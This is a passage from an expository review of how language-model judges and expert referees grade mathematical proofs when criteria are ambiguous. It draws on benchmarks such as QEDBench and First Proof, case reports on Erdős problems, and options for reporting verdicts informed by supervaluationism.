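The reported improvement of 26.4% is the average of the four relative gains, but the best of the four judges did not improve. The bandit formula contributes less than the defences do. For Qwen3.5-27B, rating every defence five times (40 ratings in total) gave a kappa of 0.56. The formula reached 0.57 with 16 ratings, so its main benefit is saving computation.

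One of the published cases shows how the method can hide an ambiguity. A solution to the fifth problem shifted an index by one in a sum. The defence of grade 7 called this a transcription slip, and the defence of grade 5 called it a critical algebraic error. The judge gave both defences the top rating. MABGrader returned 5, which matched the expert grade, only because it breaks ties in favour of the lower grade. (The formal description of the method says instead that it breaks ties at random.)

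Ospanov and colleagues defend the tie-break by arguing that professional graders withhold credit when the evidence is ambiguous. That policy is reasonable, but a user who sees only the 5 won't know that the judge rated a 7 equally fair. Reporting both top-rated grades would preserve that information without extra computation. The method also needs a marking scheme and a reference solution, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

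### Score inflation in university-level proofs

QEDBench covers more advanced mathematics, with 272 upper-undergraduate and early graduate problems in ten subjects, including analysis and graph theory. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them.

Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro draft two rubrics for each problem, an "expert" rubric that allows trivial steps to remain implicit and a "course-specific" one that requires textbook derivations. Gemini 3.0 Pro checked the drafts, and the human experts then revised them repeatedly until the rubrics matched their own grading. This process recorded some of the experts' unwritten conventions, but Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that it may also favour GPT-5.2 Pro, which later served as one of the seven judges.

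The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges. The approximate figures follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate.

| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but mostly because its two kinds of error cancelled out. Out of every 1,000 proofs, it passed about 128 that the experts had failed and failed about 83 that they had passed. All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

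The gap between model and expert scores also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower than the experts, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in standard contour integrals, while the models penalize them. If so, making a judge stricter overall would reduce its errors in combinatorics but increase them in complex analysis.

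Some of the judges' errors are clear-cut. One attempted proof ended mid-word after restating the theorem and giving a plan to prove both directions. The expert gave it 0, but five judges gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. Another solution used circular reasoning to argue that a map leaves every rational number unchanged. The expert gave it 0.5, but all seven judges gave it full marks.

Other disagreements may come from reading the problem differently. One problem asked for a proof that any cut in a graph is a disjoint union of minimal cuts. GPT-5 Pro's solution assumed the graph was finite. The expert took off points for this because the theorem also holds for infinite graphs, but several judges gave full marks. The problem is in the benchmark's algorithms section, and in algorithms courses "graph" usually means a finite graph. Adding "possibly infinite" to the problem would show whether the judges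 had missed a gap or followed that convention.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether a different rubric changes how well GPT-5.2 Pro agrees with the experts. The correlation between its grades and theirs was 0.69 when it used the expert rubric and 0.67 when it used the course-specific one. They infer that the model's own standard of correctness overrides its instructions, and that more detailed prompts will help little.

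The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The experts graded only with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly should have agreed with them less. The near-identical correlations are consistent with a judge whose grades depend little on the rubric, but they don't show how much a clearer rubric would help. The experts didn't follow their rubric closely either. According to the study, they often deducted half the marks or more when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip a core derivation, although their rubric was the more permissive one. Some of the reference labels may therefore reflect a stricter standard than the rubric the judges received.

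The first prompt told the judges to return only a score, and a second prompt then asked them to justify it. In Mahmud's hardware study, reviewers were more accurate when they explained first, so asking for the score first may have made some judges look worse. A justification written after the score is also weaker evidence of which reading produced the score.

### Graders who could abstain

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), thirteen former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. They could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain in borderline cases, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

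That low figure partly reflects careful preparation. Four experienced graders first assessed about 300 proofs, and about a third of these went to two graders. Dekoninck and colleagues used the disagreements to revise the instructions, which specify what omissions a correct proof may contain and how many mistakes are acceptable.

Two graders assessed about 10% of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one grader had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. Once a criterion specifies what counts as an acceptable omission, most of the remaining disagreement between experts may come from mistakes rather than ambiguity.

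The graders disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs they had in common, more than three times the percentage marked uncertain. This makes sense if most disagreements come from overlooked errors, because a grader who misses an error has no reason to feel uncertain. Uncertainty marks can therefore identify borderline proofs, but many wrong verdicts will not be marked.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate each grader's error rate, p, from the 90.4% agreement. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. The calculation assumes that graders err independently. If they tend to overlook the same subtle gaps, the true error rate is higher.

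The best judge in the original 2025 test, GPT-5, matched 89.3% of the human labels in a single run and 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the judge's errors are unrelated to the graders', a judge that matches 90.8% of the labels is right about 95% of the time.

However, some of that success may come from superficial cues. *Scaling Generative Verifiers* describes a small classifier that predicted the verdict from a numerical summary of the text and matched 75% of the labels on the same test set. Geometry proofs in the corpus were usually wrong, and models that wrote better proofs also tended to separate sections with a row of hyphens. A rule based only on the word "triangle" and those hyphens scored 65%, above GPT-4.1's 61%. This was only slightly better than rejecting every proof, which would have scored 64% because 36% of the test proofs were correct.

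Giving the judges a reference solution made little difference on this task. GPT-5's accuracy was 89.3% without one and 89.0% with one, and no other judge gained as much as 5 points. Ospanov and colleagues' stronger judges gained more from the extra material. They had to assign partial credit, which, unlike a verdict of correct or incorrect, depends on the marking scheme.

### Wrong proofs that survive a second check

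A judge with high accuracy on a mixed set of proofs can still be unreliable on hard problems. In November 2025, *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* used GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs by a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B. There were 24 proofs for each of problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them.

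The judge's accuracy was 41/48, or 85.4%. The paper gives 87.2%, which is an arithmetic error. All 48 proofs were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. At this false acceptance rate of 14.6%, a search that produced 100 wrong attempts would give a mathematician about 15 wrong proofs marked as correct.

The researchers tried putting a correct solution in the prompt and taking the majority of five verdicts, but neither solved the problem. Voting can't help if the judge overlooks the same error on most runs. Ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, since a critical error makes a proof invalid however large a gap the criterion allows.

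The test has only two problems, and GPT-5 has several successors. But Grayzel's panel of newer models also passed some wrong proofs unanimously.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to make errors easier to find by reducing ambiguity. In a formal language such as Lean, every step has exactly one meaning. Their method keeps ordinary mathematical language but has a model rewrite the proof as modules, each stating its premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct.

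In one olympiad proof, an earlier lemma established that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as the stronger claim that all nonzero elements of the set have the same sign. The mismatch is easier to notice when the premise appears beside the argument that relies on it. Rewriting a proof this way can distort it, so an optional step compares the new version with the original and repairs any differences.

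Another model turns the list of errors into a verdict, using a written description of how strict to be. An author preparing a paper for publication might want to hear about every typo, while someone screening proofs might not. The description makes how large a gap is acceptable an explicit part of the criterion.

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary judge on 200 olympiad-level proofs and 100 research papers whose authors later disclosed errors. Both approaches found about 90% of the errors in the olympiad proofs, but the new method raised fewer false alarms. On the research papers, the new method found considerably more of the errors than the ordinary judge did. The false alarm count for the papers is an upper bound, because a paper may contain real errors that its authors never disclosed. The third test set, FirstProofGradingBench, comes from expert referees' reports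 on AI attempts at research problems. It has 16 proofs with 24 marked errors, so one proof can noticeably change a judge's score.

### What happens to disputed proofs

Ospanov and colleagues describe the intended grading standard as several graders, a rubric and a process for reconciling scores. Reconciliation keeps disputed proofs in the benchmark, but the final label doesn't show that the graders disagreed. A benchmark can instead leave these proofs out. The Open Proof Corpus did this in a limited way by letting graders mark a problem or solution as malformed so that the researchers could remove it.

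Leaving out disputed proofs can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose two experts grade 100 proofs, agree on 80 and settle the other 20 by discussion. If a judge matches the final label on 76 of the 80 agreed proofs and 11 of the 20 disputed ones, its accuracy is 95% on the agreed proofs but 87% on all 100.

| Proofs included | Judge matches the label |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 87% |
| Only the 80 on which the experts agreed at first | 95% |

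The judge is the same in both rows. The second score is higher partly because labels are more reliable when two experts agree on them. But the second score also excludes the proofs that divided the experts, which were probably the hardest. Comparing the judge's 95% with the experts' original agreement of 80% would be especially misleading, because only the experts' figure includes the disputed proofs.

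Whether it is fair to exclude proofs on which experts disagreed depends on why they disagreed. If a problem can reasonably be read in two ways, no single label can test a judge's skill, so there is a good case for leaving the proof out of the accuracy score. If one expert overlooked an error, as usually happened in the Open Proof Corpus, the proof has a correct verdict, and judges need to be tested on proofs of this kind. A benchmark that removes both kinds without recording why the experts disagreed also loses any evidence of how judges respond to ambiguity.

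Ospanov and colleagues' second dataset suggests that judges can score higher just because the items are clearer. Claude Opus 4.6 planted errors in solutions to match a target grade, and two experts who audited 50 of the results never differed by more than one point. Judges' weighted kappa was about 0.07 higher on these solutions than on those in which people planted the errors. Ospanov and colleagues attribute the difference to less ambiguity in how each line of the marking scheme applied, but the model's errors may also have been easier to spot.

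MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, now avoids most grading disputes through its choice of tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena's three current benchmarks, none of which requires experts to grade proofs. The first asks for a final answer, and reviewers check beforehand that each question has a single answer and includes every assumption it needs. The second asks for formal proofs, which Lean checks. The third asks models to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to check whether the model claimed one.

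The platform's researchers tested their current judge on all earlier final-answer questions, and it agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of responses. The judge only had to decide whether two answers were mathematically equivalent, so the figure doesn't indicate how often a current model would agree with experts about a full written proof.

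## Case reports: mathematical problems that could be read two ways

Mathematicians who work on open problems are less free than benchmark designers to pick problems that have only one reading, because the statement of an open problem may be decades old, carelessly worded or copied from an incorrect source.

### Correct as written, wrong as meant

Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system that Feng and colleagues ran on 700 Erdős problems in December 2025, produced 212 answers that passed its own verifier. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these down to 27, and specialists then examined those closely. The final count for all 212 was:

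| Result | Answers | Share of the 200 with a clear verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |
| Ambiguous | 12 | not included |

The verifier is a language model judge, and how well it did depends on which reading of the problem is used as the criterion. Of the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 63 (31.5%) solved the problem as written, but only 13 (6.5%) solved the problem Erdős had in mind.

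People marked 12 answers as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it matters for a rate this low. Counting all 12 as answers to the intended problem would raise the share to 11.8% (25 of 212), and keeping them in the total but counting none would lower it to 6.1%. Nobody graded the answers to the other 488 problems, so the number of good answers the verifier rejected is unknown.

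Of the 13 successes, two were new solutions to whole problems, and three were new solutions to one part of a problem with several parts. The other eight problems already had solutions, which Aletheia either found in the literature or rediscovered.

These rates describe an old system, and AI has since solved far harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures chosen for their difficulty and interest, all open in August 2026, and its results page lists 17 as solved by 29 October. A stronger system will produce fewer flawed proofs, but it can still solve the wrong problem if the statement is wrong or relies on a convention unfamiliar to the system.

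### What went wrong in the other 50

Some of the 50 statements were missing a condition or contained an error, either on the website that lists the problems or in Erdős's own papers. More often, Aletheia used a technical term in a valid sense that differed from the website's. Feng and colleagues mention the two kinds of convolution described earlier and "strong versus weak completeness" as examples.

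Under a common weak definition, a set of whole numbers is complete if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different members. A strong definition requires this to remain true after removing any finite number of members. The powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are weakly complete, because every positive whole number has a binary expansion. They are not strongly complete, because without the 1 every sum is even. A valid proof about "complete" sets under one definition can therefore be irrelevant to a problem that uses the other.

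An unintended reading often made the problem trivial, which gives a reader some warning, but Erdős-75 was an exception. The problem concerns a graph, a collection of points (vertices) with lines joining some of them. The graph's chromatic number, the number of colours needed so that joined vertices never share a colour, must be ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. But for every ε > 0, each finite part of the graph with n vertices must also contain a set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices with no lines between them, once n is large enough.

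Aletheia's solution has three steps:

1. A theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020 provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any part with n vertices needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours.
2. Vertices of the same colour are never joined, so the most common colour gives at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) vertices with no lines between them. If n is 65,536, seven colours are enough, and one of them must cover at least 9,363 vertices.
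3. Since log₂ log₂ n grows more slowly than any power of n, this number eventually exceeds n^(1−ε).

The argument is correct, but outside experts pointed out that the listed problem wasn't the intended one. Feng and colleagues describe a stronger version of the problem, which adds the missing condition that the whole graph has only ℵ₁ vertices. Aletheia's proof places no limit on the number of vertices.

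The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper by Erdős, which contained the mistake. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers. A judge given the listed problem and Aletheia's proof would have been right to pass the proof. Checking the website against the 1995 paper would not have revealed the mistake. To find it, someone had to compare the three papers or already know the subject.

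### Erdős-728: choosing the problem after the first proof

People agreed on the intended reading of Erdős-728 only after an AI system had proved a different statement. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Read literally, this question is trivial. If a = n, both products equal n!·b!, so the divisibility holds, and the gap is b, which can be arbitrarily large.

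According to Sothanaphan, Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026 by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle had worked from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Participants in the website's forum counted the proof as a partial result and identified the version they considered the real problem. On 5 January, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version. The model answered yes, and Aristotle produced a new formal proof on 6 January.

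The final theorem shows that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, infinitely many triples (a, b, n) satisfy the divisibility condition with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and the gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The limit on a rules out the trivial solution, in which a = n.

Both of Aristotle's proofs were formal, so doubts about the argument were not why the first one counted as partial. The forum's choice of version is an informed judgment, since Erdős died in 1996 and could not be asked. Later work made the exact choice less important, because a stronger theorem can settle several versions of a vague question at once. Terence Tao, one of the participants, observed that the argument also works for much larger gaps, up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c.

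### How First Proof's referees graded 39 solutions

First Proof, a project led by four mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but not published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four systems on ten problems. Technical errors prevented one system from answering one problem, leaving the 39 solutions mentioned earlier. Two or three experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the project's editors used their reports to reach a single decision on each.

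| Category | Meaning | Editors' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to address | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two categories count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions decides whether a solution passes. When referees asked where that line was, the editors gave them a working rule for any solution with a mathematical error or gap. The solution needed minor revisions if the referee trusted another specialist to fix the problem without the referee reviewing the correction, and major revisions otherwise.

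Under this rule, referees decide what should happen next instead of judging how large a gap is. That is easier to apply, though two referees may still differ in how much they trust a correction they haven't seen. The editors also told referees that a comprehensible and correct solution should never be rated below minor revisions because of poor writing or missing citations. One solution to Problem 7 passed for this reason, although the referees agreed that it would not meet publication standards.

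The editors' summaries describe a few splits or near-splits:

- **Problem 1, ProofCouncil.** One referee considered the solution essentially flawless, and the other asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. It passed under either recommendation.
- **Problem 8, ProofCouncil.** The referees debated between major revisions and rejection. The solution relied on a "fact" that it wrongly attributed to the literature. They thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the solution.
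- **Problem 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.** All three referees recommended major revisions, but one placed the solution between that category and rejection, because it didn't prove the main technical result it needed.

Both difficult cases on Problems 8 and 10 were between major revisions and rejection, a distinction the working rule didn't cover. None of the summaries describes referees split between minor and major revisions. Referees can agree on which proof is missing but disagree about whether its absence is a flaw in a good strategy or a sign that the strategy won't work.

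The referees would probably have disagreed more than this record shows if they had worked entirely alone. They were told to form their own judgments, but they met in person for two days and could ask one another for mathematical clarification. The pass line also seems to have been less clear than the final decisions imply. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten and attributes the uncertainty to answers near a "somewhat murky threshold".

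Problem 3 was ambiguous in a different way. It asks for which values of p an inequality about weighted random sums always holds. A literal reading requires the full set of values, which the people who posed it did not have. They could prove the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, suspected that it might hold up to 1/3, and expected a proof of that to be very hard. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

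That verdict is sensible if the criterion is "makes correct and substantial progress", but a judge that required a complete answer would have failed both this solution and the authors' own. Another system proved the inequality only for p = 1/k, by a known method, and added a false conjecture about the remaining values. The referees rejected that solution. The question doesn't specify how much progress counts as an answer, so the referees had to decide that themselves.

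### Why the third batch needs separate totals

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. These totals can't be added to the second batch's because the grading changed along with the problems and systems.

| | Second batch, June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the result | One of four categories | A correctness score from −1 to 1, with separate scores for exposition and attribution |
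| Counts as correct | Essentially flawless or minor revisions | Correctness score of at least 0.5 |
| System chooses not to answer | No special rule | 0 |
| Longest known solution allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |

In First Proof's second batch, "minor revisions" could mean that a proof contained a small error or that it was correct but did not cite earlier work. Two solutions to Problem 1 received that verdict because of missing citations. The separate scores described in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) remove this ambiguity.

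The scoring also gives systems a reason to decline problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. In the second batch, an openly incomplete solution could receive the same rejection as a wrong proof presented with confidence.

First Proof compares the batches and states that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than before. OpenAI's model went from five passes to seven. But the published decisions give ProofCouncil six passes in the second batch, so its nine passes are an increase of three. The increase is two only if ProofCouncil also gets credit for Problem 6, which it couldn't answer because of technical errors but which the editors thought it would plausibly have solved.

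Average scores can also hide disagreement between referees. The published chart for the third batch shows averages, apparently taken over the referees. If one referee gave a solution 1 for correctness and another gave it 0, the average of 0.5 would count as correct, just as it would if both had given 0.5.

### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof would settle many arguments about gaps, because a proof that relies on an unproved "fact" does not pass Lean's check. *FrontierMath Erdős* also uses a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement that the benchmark supplied, with the same definitions and only Lean's standard axioms. A system therefore can't pass by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

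None of these checks establishes that the supplied statement matches the original problem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, points out that a translation into formal language can be provable and still change the meaning of its source. Lean can settle one of the two questions in the discursive dilemma example, whether a solution solves the problem as formally written, but a person still has to judge the other, whether the wording matches the author's intent.

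For *FrontierMath Erdős*, that person was Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website. Fifty of the 68 formal statements came from an existing public library. An automated pipeline generated the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. Where a problem contained several possible questions, he chose the one that best captured its "spirit", usually the hardest. His choices are still one expert's judgment, but the benchmark publishes every statement, so other mathematicians can object to them.

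Erdős-741 shows what can happen when people don't make that choice in advance. Part of the problem depends on the "density" of a set of whole numbers, and the word has at least three meanings. Let d(n) be the share of the numbers from 1 to n that belong to the set:

- The exact density is the limit of d(n) as n grows, if there is one.
- The upper density is the largest value that d(n) keeps coming back to or approaching.
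- The lower density is the smallest such value.

The set of numbers with an odd number of binary digits (1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on) has an upper density of 2/3 and a lower density of 1/3, but no exact density. As n grows, d(n), the fraction of the numbers from 1 to n that are in the set, keeps swinging between about 2/3 and about 1/3.

An AI system that searched for formal proofs disproved the claim in Erdős-741 for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remains open. The two formal proofs give opposite answers to what looks like a single question, but both are valid, so a judge has no error to find. The same system resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, but *FrontierMath Erdős* describes only four of the seven problems as unambiguously resolved.

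Computers can catch some bad translations of math problems into formal statements. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses problems that each have exactly one right answer. A model translates each problem into a formal statement with a space for the answer, and other models try to prove the statement with different answers filled in. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the translation must be wrong. This test flagged translations by GPT-5.6 Sol for 11 of 626 problems (1.8%). The true share of bad translations may be higher, because the test misses those that change the problem but still have only one answer, and those for which the models fail to find the second proof.

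The question of meaning became more pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems at once. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Those results now need only a comparison of the two statements, which takes much less time than refereeing a long proof but still requires someone who knows the field. The other results also need their proofs checked.

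### What the cases cannot show about general rates

These cases show several ways a valid proof can answer the wrong question, but not how often judges of technical work face an ambiguous criterion.

Selection bias is the main difficulty with these case reports. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Tao's complaint about reports of AI solving open problems: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Publicized misreadings are probably atypical too, because someone had to care enough about the problem to notice them. Erdős-728 received close attention partly because it was a candidate for the first Erdős problem that AI had fully solved on its own.

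Feng and colleagues avoided selective reporting by publishing results for all 700 problems, but their finding that 50 of 63 technically correct answers missed the intended problem applies to one unusual collection. Its statements come from decades of papers and lectures, and Aletheia didn't have the website's list of conventions. Textbook exercises or carefully written specifications should cause fewer misreadings. Problems with faulty statements may also be the easiest to solve, since a missing condition often makes a problem trivial. That would make misreadings more common among the correct answers than among all 700 problems.

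First Proof, by contrast, looked for problems that a language model could understand, and a referee checked each human solution for clarity before the test. Ambiguous statements are therefore probably rarer there than in ordinary research. The test also had only ten problems. Even if they were a random sample of research problems, a score of seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

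*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) is better suited to estimating rates because it tests models on randomly sampled conjectures from recent papers. A similar sample could show how often mathematical statements have two defensible readings, but only if experts recorded the readings they found as well as whether each proof was correct.

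## How to report a verdict when the criterion is ambiguous

A user who sees only "correct" or "incorrect" can't tell whether the verdict depends on how the judges interpreted the criterion. A report can show this in several ways, but each leaves out some information.

### The argument against silently choosing one reading

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue against what they call ambiguity collapse. This happens when a language model picks one of a term's several legitimate interpretations without the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning. People and institutions also pick interpretations all the time, but the paper describes three differences. A model applies its interpretation to very many cases. Users tend to treat its answer as final, while they might treat a colleague's as a starting point. And institutions usually have identifiable decision-makers, recorded reasons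 and a way to appeal.

One example is a US insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model, which answered yes without qualification, though other prompts led to the opposite answer. Without a model, a judge would ordinarily compare definitions and give public reasons for choosing one, which others could criticise or appeal.

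A criterion can be ambiguous even when all the judges agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of models applied Anthropic's written principles for its AI systems and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit. If the models had all agreed, "humanity's benefit" would still have had several reasonable interpretations, but nobody would have noticed.

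The argument applies only partly to technical criteria. Most of the paper's examples are contested words such as "harmful" and "qualified", and the paper doesn't cover terms that have one clearly correct sense in context. Whoever wrote "runs in O(n log n) time" probably had one sense in mind, so there is little reason to leave the meaning undecided. But a judge that doesn't state which sense it used can still mislead the user. An engineer who needs a time bound that holds on every run might rely on a pass that was based on expected time. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such harm occurs.

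A decision often needs one answer. A programming contest has to accept or reject each entry, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models frequently have to choose an interpretation to be useful. A report can give one answer and still state the premise behind it, as in "Correct, taking the bound to apply to expected time." Stating the premise this way is the explicit completion step in Pan and colleagues' identified-first evaluation. The premise also matters if the verdict later becomes a reference label for testing other judges.

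### Five ways to report the same panel

The panel of five judges that split 3–2 on randomised quicksort could lead to any of these reports:

| Format | Report | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Three of five judges answered "correct" | Why the judges disagreed |
| Response sets | All five judges consider both verdicts reasonable | Which reading leads to which verdict |
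| A verdict for each reading | Correct for expected time, incorrect for worst-case time | Which reading the criterion's author meant |
| A verdict only if every reading supports it | No verdict | Whether the program passes under any reading |
| Abstention with referral | The author of the criterion will decide | Anything about the program until the author replies |

A panel of five judges can split 3–2 because some judges made mistakes or because they read the criterion differently. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time and errs independently. When the criterion is clear, the panel will split 3–2 on about 26% of items. When the criterion is ambiguous, if each judge makes no mistakes but has a 60% chance of taking one reading and a 40% chance of taking the other, the panel will split 3–2 on about 58% of items. A narrow split is therefore some evidence of ambiguity. But if only one item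 in ten has an ambiguous criterion, 80% of the 3–2 splits will still come from mistakes.

These figures support the usual defence of majority voting, that it takes few resources and is often adequate when errors are random. On a clear criterion, the majority of five such judges is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time when the vote is 3–2, which is no better than a single judge. Narrow splits therefore deserve a closer look whatever their cause. But when every judge takes the same reading of an ambiguous criterion, vote shares don't reveal the ambiguity.

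**Response sets.** These can reveal an ambiguity that a forced choice hides, but they don't link the verdicts to readings.

A report can give a separate verdict for each reading of the criterion. The judges assess the program twice, once with "expected" written into the criterion and once with "worst-case". If they still split 3–2 under each reading, they are making mistakes, the question is hard, or the new wording is also ambiguous.

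This format gives the user the most information, but it takes more judging. It can also make an unusual reading look as natural as the standard one, so the report should mention who would use each reading. For example, someone building a system with a strict deadline may need a worst-case bound.

The judge gives a verdict only if every reading of the criterion supports it. Suppose the criterion is that a sorting algorithm uses O(n log n) comparisons, which could mean in the worst case or on average. Merge sort meets this bound even in the worst case, so it passes under both readings. Selection sort always makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so it fails under both. Randomised quicksort meets the bound on average but not in the worst case, so it gets no verdict. The report needs all three outcomes, because reporting only passes would put selection sort and quicksort in the same group.

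This rule suits the engineer with the deadline. A contest organiser might prefer to accept a program that is correct under any listed reading, because contestants shouldn't lose marks for an unclear question.

A judge can abstain and refer the case to someone else. This avoids an arbitrary verdict, but the user learns very little from a bare "ambiguous". Abstentions can also distort totals that leave them out, as with the 12 answers to Erdős problems that graders set aside as ambiguous. An abstention is more useful if the judge includes the verdict for each reading of the criterion, so that whoever receives the case only has to choose between the readings.

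### The link to supervaluationism

The rule that every reading must support a verdict closely parallels supervaluationism, a philosophical account of vagueness. On this account, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Fine (1975) developed the account in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* and gave a matching rule for ambiguity, under which an ambiguous sentence is true if it is true on every disambiguation.

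Fine's example is "John went to the bank", where John went to fish, not to get money. The sentence is true if "bank" means a river bank and false if it means a money bank, so it is neither true nor false until the meaning is specified. But "John went to the bank or he did not" is true, because it holds under either meaning.

The same rule can be written for verdicts. Let v_r be 1 if the work is correct under reading r and 0 if it is incorrect:

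- If the smallest v_r is 1, the work is correct under every reading.
- If the largest v_r is 0, it is incorrect under every reading.
- If the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, the verdict depends on the reading.

For quicksort, v_r is 1 when the criterion is read as expected time and 0 when it is read as worst-case time, so the third case applies. Pan and colleagues' test for whether a rubric supports a winner has the same structure but uses permitted weightings instead of readings.

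The contest organiser's rule also has a philosophical counterpart in subvaluationism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes this as the view that a statement is true if at least one way of making it precise makes it true, and false if at least one makes it false. Quicksort would then be both correct and incorrect, so an organiser who accepts it also needs a rule that a pass overrides a fail.

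The verdict "correct under both listed readings" is accurate whether or not an ambiguous sentence is itself true when all its readings are, so a report doesn't have to take a side on that question. David Lewis held that such a sentence is true. Michael Tye objected that it has no truth value until someone disambiguates it, and that we can say only that it would have been true either way.

A more practical objection is that the number of possible readings has no limit, and with enough readings, almost no work would be correct under all of them. For example, if the items to be sorted are long strings, someone could count character comparisons instead of item comparisons, and then even merge sort might exceed the bound.

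The list of readings stays short because a reading matters only if it changes a verdict, and because some combinations make little sense. For example, if a criterion limits both time and memory without specifying "expected" or "worst-case" for either, there are four combinations. But an author who meant expected time probably meant expected memory too, which leaves two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that supervaluationism preserves the laws of classical logic only if a word has the same interpretation throughout a sentence.

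A vague boundary allows many readings, but a grader often needs to check only the two extremes. Suppose a proof may omit "short" computations, and reasonable graders would set the limit anywhere from 2 to 10 lines. A proof that omits a one-line computation passes at both extremes, and a proof that omits a 15-line computation fails at both. If the omitted computation is five lines long, the verdict depends on the limit.

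The extremes are themselves vague, because some reasonable grader might allow 11 lines. Fine discusses this as higher-order vagueness, meaning that there are borderline cases of being a borderline case. No list of readings can fully avoid it, so someone has to decide which readings are admissible. Publishing the list lets other people object to the choice.

### Who should receive a referral

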